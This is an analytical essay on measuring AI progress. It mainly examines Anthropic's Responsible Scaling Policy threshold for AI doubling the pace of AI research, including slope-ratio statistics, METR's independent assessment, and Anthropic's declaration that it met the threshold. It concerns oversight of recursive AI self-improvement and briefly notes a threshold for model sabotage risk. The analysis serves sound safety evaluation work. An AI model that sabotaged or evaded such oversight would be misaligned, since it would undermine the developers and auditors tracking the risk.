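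Nothing obvious keeps the split between R&D and serving compute stable, and demand is now pushing it toward serving users. In *The Epoch Brief* of June 1, 2026, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimate that the world's supply of tokens is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand appears to be growing about tenfold. If a company starts with Anthropic's split, and its R&D compute grows threefold a year while its serving compute grows fivefold, the R&D share falls from 60% to 35% in two years. To detect such a change, a forecaster needs several years of accounts from the same company. The logarithm of the ratio of R&D to serving compute is a better quantity to test than the R&D share, because the share can't exceed 100% and has to level off as it nears that limit.

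### Reinforcement learning and pretraining

Reinforcement learning follows pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text. The few public figures comparing the compute used in the two stages measure slightly different things. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, Epoch AI had to assume a range of 1% to 30% of the compute used to train the base model. Based on DeepSeek's published figures, the extra training for its R1 model, released in January 2025, took about 5% as much compute as training the base model. In December 2025, DeepSeek put reinforcement learning for a later model at over 10% of pretraining cost. xAI described its reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as at the scale of pretraining.

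The ratio of post-training compute to pretraining compute has clearly risen since 2024, but it never had a stable range. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI, under pressure from competitors, put as much post-training (everything after pretraining, including reinforcement learning) as it could into a smaller model. Scaling up post-training further would have required more experiments than OpenAI had time or compute for, or training data it didn't have. Those obstacles are temporary, so they give little reason to expect the ratio to stay at its current level.

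A rising ratio can hide a slowdown in pretraining. Suppose reinforcement learning goes from 10% of pretraining compute to 100% in one year while total training compute grows fivefold. The total rises from 1.1 units to 5.5, of which pretraining is 2.75, so pretraining has grown less than threefold. If the ratio then stays at 100% and pretraining keeps its pace, growth in the total drops from fivefold to 2.75-fold. (The effect on the time horizon is covered in "How much evidence is enough".)

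Something similar happened to language models as a whole. Training compute for the ten largest grew very fast until they caught up with other kinds of AI around mid-2020, and then growth slowed to about fivefold a year. A single trend line from June 2017 to May 2024 gives about tenfold a year, twice the later rate. The growth rate from the catch-up period would have been a poor guide to the following years, and the same is probably true of reinforcement learning.

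Reinforcement learning also complicates the measurement of training compute. Epoch AI excluded the two AlphaGo programs partly because they used most of their compute to generate their own training data. Language models also generate training data when they attempt problems during reinforcement learning. If this takes up half of a model's training compute, leaving it out halves the total, a difference of about five months of growth on the current trend. A forecaster should therefore count this compute the same way throughout the series, or a change in accounting could look like a break in the trend.

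## Anthropic's test for a doubled pace of progress

Anthropic has to judge whether its old rate of progress still holds, because its safety policy depends on the answer. The Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. The danger is a feedback loop in which better AI helps build still better AI faster. Anthropic wants to catch such a loop early, so it needs to recognize the change quickly.

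### The threshold and its baseline

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 7, 2026) describes the version of the threshold then in force. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic's shorthand for the second case is "compressing two years of AI R&D progress into one".

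Only acceleration caused by AI counts toward the test, because hiring or extra computing could also raise the pace without any feedback loop. Anthropic therefore uses the overall pace only as a first check. If it hasn't risen, AI probably isn't speeding up progress, and if it has, someone still has to find out whether AI is the cause. This check can miss AI's effect when other sources of progress are slowing, since AI could be making up the difference while the overall pace stays the same.

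On July 8, 2026, Anthropic put version 3.4 of the policy into force. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes its two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as at the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
- The cause is plausibly automated research rather than faster growth in computing or other inputs.

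Using the fastest earlier rate as the baseline makes the threshold harder to reach. But the new version also counts expected progress, and it requires only the overall pace to double, whereas in April Anthropic required AI's contribution alone to double it. Suppose the pace rises from 14 points a year to 28 and AI causes three quarters of the increase. The overall pace has doubled, but AI's contribution alone would have raised it only to 24.5 points a year, a factor of 1.75.

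Crossing the threshold doesn't automatically stop Anthropic from training or releasing models. Earlier versions of the policy linked each threshold to a fixed level of safeguards. Under the newer approach described in the April system card, Anthropic must say which thresholds it has crossed and assess the overall risk, and it can conclude that its safeguards keep that risk low. For example, it had already decided that another threshold, for AI with opportunities for serious sabotage, applied to Mythos Preview. It published a separate risk assessment and gave selected partners access to the model.

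### A slope ratio that depends on the break date

Anthropic measures its overall pace with the AECI, its internal version of the ECI. In April the AECI covered about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic takes each model's best score, keeps only the models that set a record, and fits a line with one bend. The slope ratio is the growth rate after the bend divided by the growth rate before it, so a doubled pace gives a ratio of 2.

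Anthropic placed the bend at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn, and the ratio of growth after the bend to growth before it ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. With the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. With the bend at Claude Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4.

A single high score can produce this pattern. If the newest model is *J* points above an old line that rises by *s* points a year, and the bend is *T* years earlier, then

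slope ratio ≈ 1 + *J*/(*s* × *T*).

Later in April, Anthropic put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a line rising by 13.6 points a year, a lead of about five months. The formula gives these ratios for a jump of that size:

| Time from the bend to the newest model | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| 61 days (bend at Opus 4.6) | 3.6 |
| 134 days (bend at Opus 4.5) | 2.2 |
| 1 year | 1.4 |
| 2 years | 1.2 |

Anthropic's fitted ratios differ somewhat from those in the table, partly because the fit also adjusts the earlier line. But the table shows why a high ratio soon after a jump is weak evidence of a faster pace. If the jump is the only change, the ratio falls toward 1 as the period after the bend gets longer, whereas it stays high if the slope has changed lastingly.

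Anthropic also recalculated the index as of each earlier release date, to check whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it comes out. It worried most about the choice of benchmarks, because another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. Few of the benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model precisely.

### Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7

Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which was only 1.0 point above the same line. That is within the usual error. Opus 4.7 had no effect on the slope ratio because Mythos Preview had already scored higher, and the series includes only records. The two results fit at least three explanations:

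- Mythos Preview was an outlier, so the old forecast is still good.
- Mythos Preview was the first of a larger class of models, as leaked information suggested. This would be a level shift of about 6 points for models of that class.
- The pace at the frontier had risen. Opus 4.7 doesn't rule this out, especially if it is a smaller model.

Opus 4.7 is also weak evidence about whether Mythos Preview would speed up later research. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview for only about seven weeks when Opus 4.7 came out, which left little time for it to help.

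Anthropic accepted that its progress had sped up, but attributed the speedup to human research. It interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and they reported no significant help from the AI models of the time. This is its most direct evidence, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic keeps the details of the advances secret.

Anthropic's other arguments are weaker. One is that the slope reflects help from models earlier than Mythos Preview, so it can't show what Mythos Preview will contribute. That is true, but it doesn't rule out that the earlier models made a difference. Anthropic also followed up several claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution, and found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought. It checked only the positive claims, so it could have missed contributions nobody had noticed.

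Technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that this would speed up progress by less than a factor of two, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large.

### METR's assessment

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on a much longer record after the bend. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of 2.5 full-time METR staff worked inside Anthropic between mid-August and late October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*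 (2026) adds that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but didn't ask to test the models itself.

METR compared growth in the AECI since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 to October 2025:

| | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 |

From this and other evidence, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

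The 95% interval understates the total uncertainty because it covers errors in the models' scores but not the choice of which models to include. The estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumptions about how difficulty varies across tasks, and METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

The extra months still help show whether Mythos Preview was a single jump or part of a lasting change in pace. After a year, a single jump of 5.8 points would give a ratio of only about 1.4, so the main estimate of 1.9 suggests that growth stayed fast. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still see one jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise no change in pace. The unreleased models don't fit that pattern well, and adding recent ones raised the estimated ratio from about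 1.7 to 1.9. A lasting change is therefore the better explanation, although some of METR's alternative estimates are low enough to fit a single jump.

METR offers two explanations for why the ratio is 1.4 with all developers but 1.9 for Anthropic alone. Anthropic's earlier results may have understated its progress, which would make 1.9 too high. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the earlier pace look too fast and 1.4 too low. If Anthropic's models set the recent pace in both calculations, the earlier pace was about 36% faster with all developers included than for Anthropic alone (1.9 ÷ 1.4).

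Anthropic may also have been catching up. In November 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 was about 3 points behind Gemini 3 Pro on the public ECI, and by June 2026 Claude Fable 5 held the record. A company that catches up with the frontier improves faster than the frontier does, so the gain would be real but wouldn't be evidence of a feedback loop.

The frontier of the public ECI showed no sign of a doubled pace through June 2026, which is another reason for caution. Todd's best guess is that the AECI contains more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model carries out many steps on its own, while mathematics has more influence at the top of the public index. If so, both indexes could be accurate measures of different skills. Todd would give more weight to the AECI because coding by AI agents matters more for a feedback loop. But the difference between the indexes makes it risky to apply Anthropic's factor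 of 1.9 to AI progress in general.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, though it says this is substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also thinks factors other than AI probably contributed a lot when progress sped up in late 2025, so the acceleration may have started for different reasons than the ones that sustain it now.

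Little of the evidence for the 80% is public. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now try far more ideas with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus. The company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, said the redactions protected commercially sensitive details that could help other companies go faster. An outsider can reasonably treat the 80% as an informed opinion from people who saw much more than they could publish.

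Informal polls provide a rough check. In October, staff estimated that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, but working 12 times as fast doesn't make AI progress 12 times as fast. Let training compute grow by *c* doublings a year and the efficiency of algorithms by *a*, so that total progress is *c* + *a*. If computing keeps its pace, doubling the total requires algorithms to improve *k* times as fast, where

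*c* + *k* × *a* = 2(*c* + *a*), so *k* = 2 + *c*/*a*.

If the two contribute equally, *k* is 3. Cotra then assumes that researchers' work and computing for experiments are equally important for finding better algorithms. If so, making researchers *u* times as fast speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of √*u*, so a threefold speed-up requires researchers to be nine times as fast. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's final estimate is around 10.

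Anthropic's April calculation implied that about 40-fold uplift would be necessary. In the same simple model, that corresponds to giving researchers' work a weight of about 0.3 instead of 0.5. The table shows how much the weight matters if *c* and *a* are equal and ideas don't get harder to find:

| Speed-up of researchers | Overall pace, weight of 0.5 | Overall pace, weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
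| 4 times (April survey) | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 12 times (October polls) | 2.2 | 1.6 |

The polls are therefore consistent with a factor above or below two, even if staff judged their own speed correctly. Staff may have misjudged it, since METR regarded the polls, taken by emoji vote, as very loose evidence.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, started from the amount of code instead. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had from 2021 to 2024. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, Kwa's models all imply that AI coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output. This supports the view that AI has accelerated progress somewhat, but in Cotra's model, doubling researchers' output is far too little to double the pace of progress.

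### Slightly below two or slightly above

The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered a factor above two plausible.

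METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR and Anthropic therefore disagreed less about the size of the speed-up than about how to describe a number this close to the threshold.

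The AECI estimate has the same problem. METR's 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 implies a standard error of about 16% on a logarithmic scale, while the main estimate of 1.9 is only 5% below two. If 1.9 is the median, the true ratio has about a 40% chance of being above two. Under the rule in "How much evidence is enough", that would justify acting for anyone who loses more than 1.5 times as much by being late as by raising a false alarm.

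More data would reduce the uncertainty only slowly. If the true ratio is 1.9, being 95% sure that it is below two would require a standard error of about 3%. Reducing the error from 16% to 3% takes about 26 times as much independent data, and Anthropic can't wait for that many new models. The choice of baseline could also determine whether the ratio reaches two, since 1.9 becomes 2 if the earlier growth rate was 5% lower. In April, Anthropic's estimates of that rate ranged from 13.6 to 15.7 points a year, a difference of 15%.

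How the policy counts AI's contribution matters just as much. If the overall ratio is 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7. The April wording required AI alone to double the pace, which at that share would take an overall ratio of 2.25. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, applied the July wording and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. A policy could avoid some of this difficulty by stating the probability at which to act, such as a 25% chance that the pace has doubled.

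Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic declared on November 10, in an amended prospectus for its stock offering, that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic had said that this model didn't meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card assessed a single model, while the declaration was about where Anthropic's research is heading.

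Anthropic based the decision on expected progress, which let it act before AECI scores could show whether the ratio was above or below two. The forecast could still be wrong. Starting from the April line, a year at the old rate would add about 14 AECI points and a year at twice that rate would add about 27, so the scores through late 2027 should show whether the faster pace continued.
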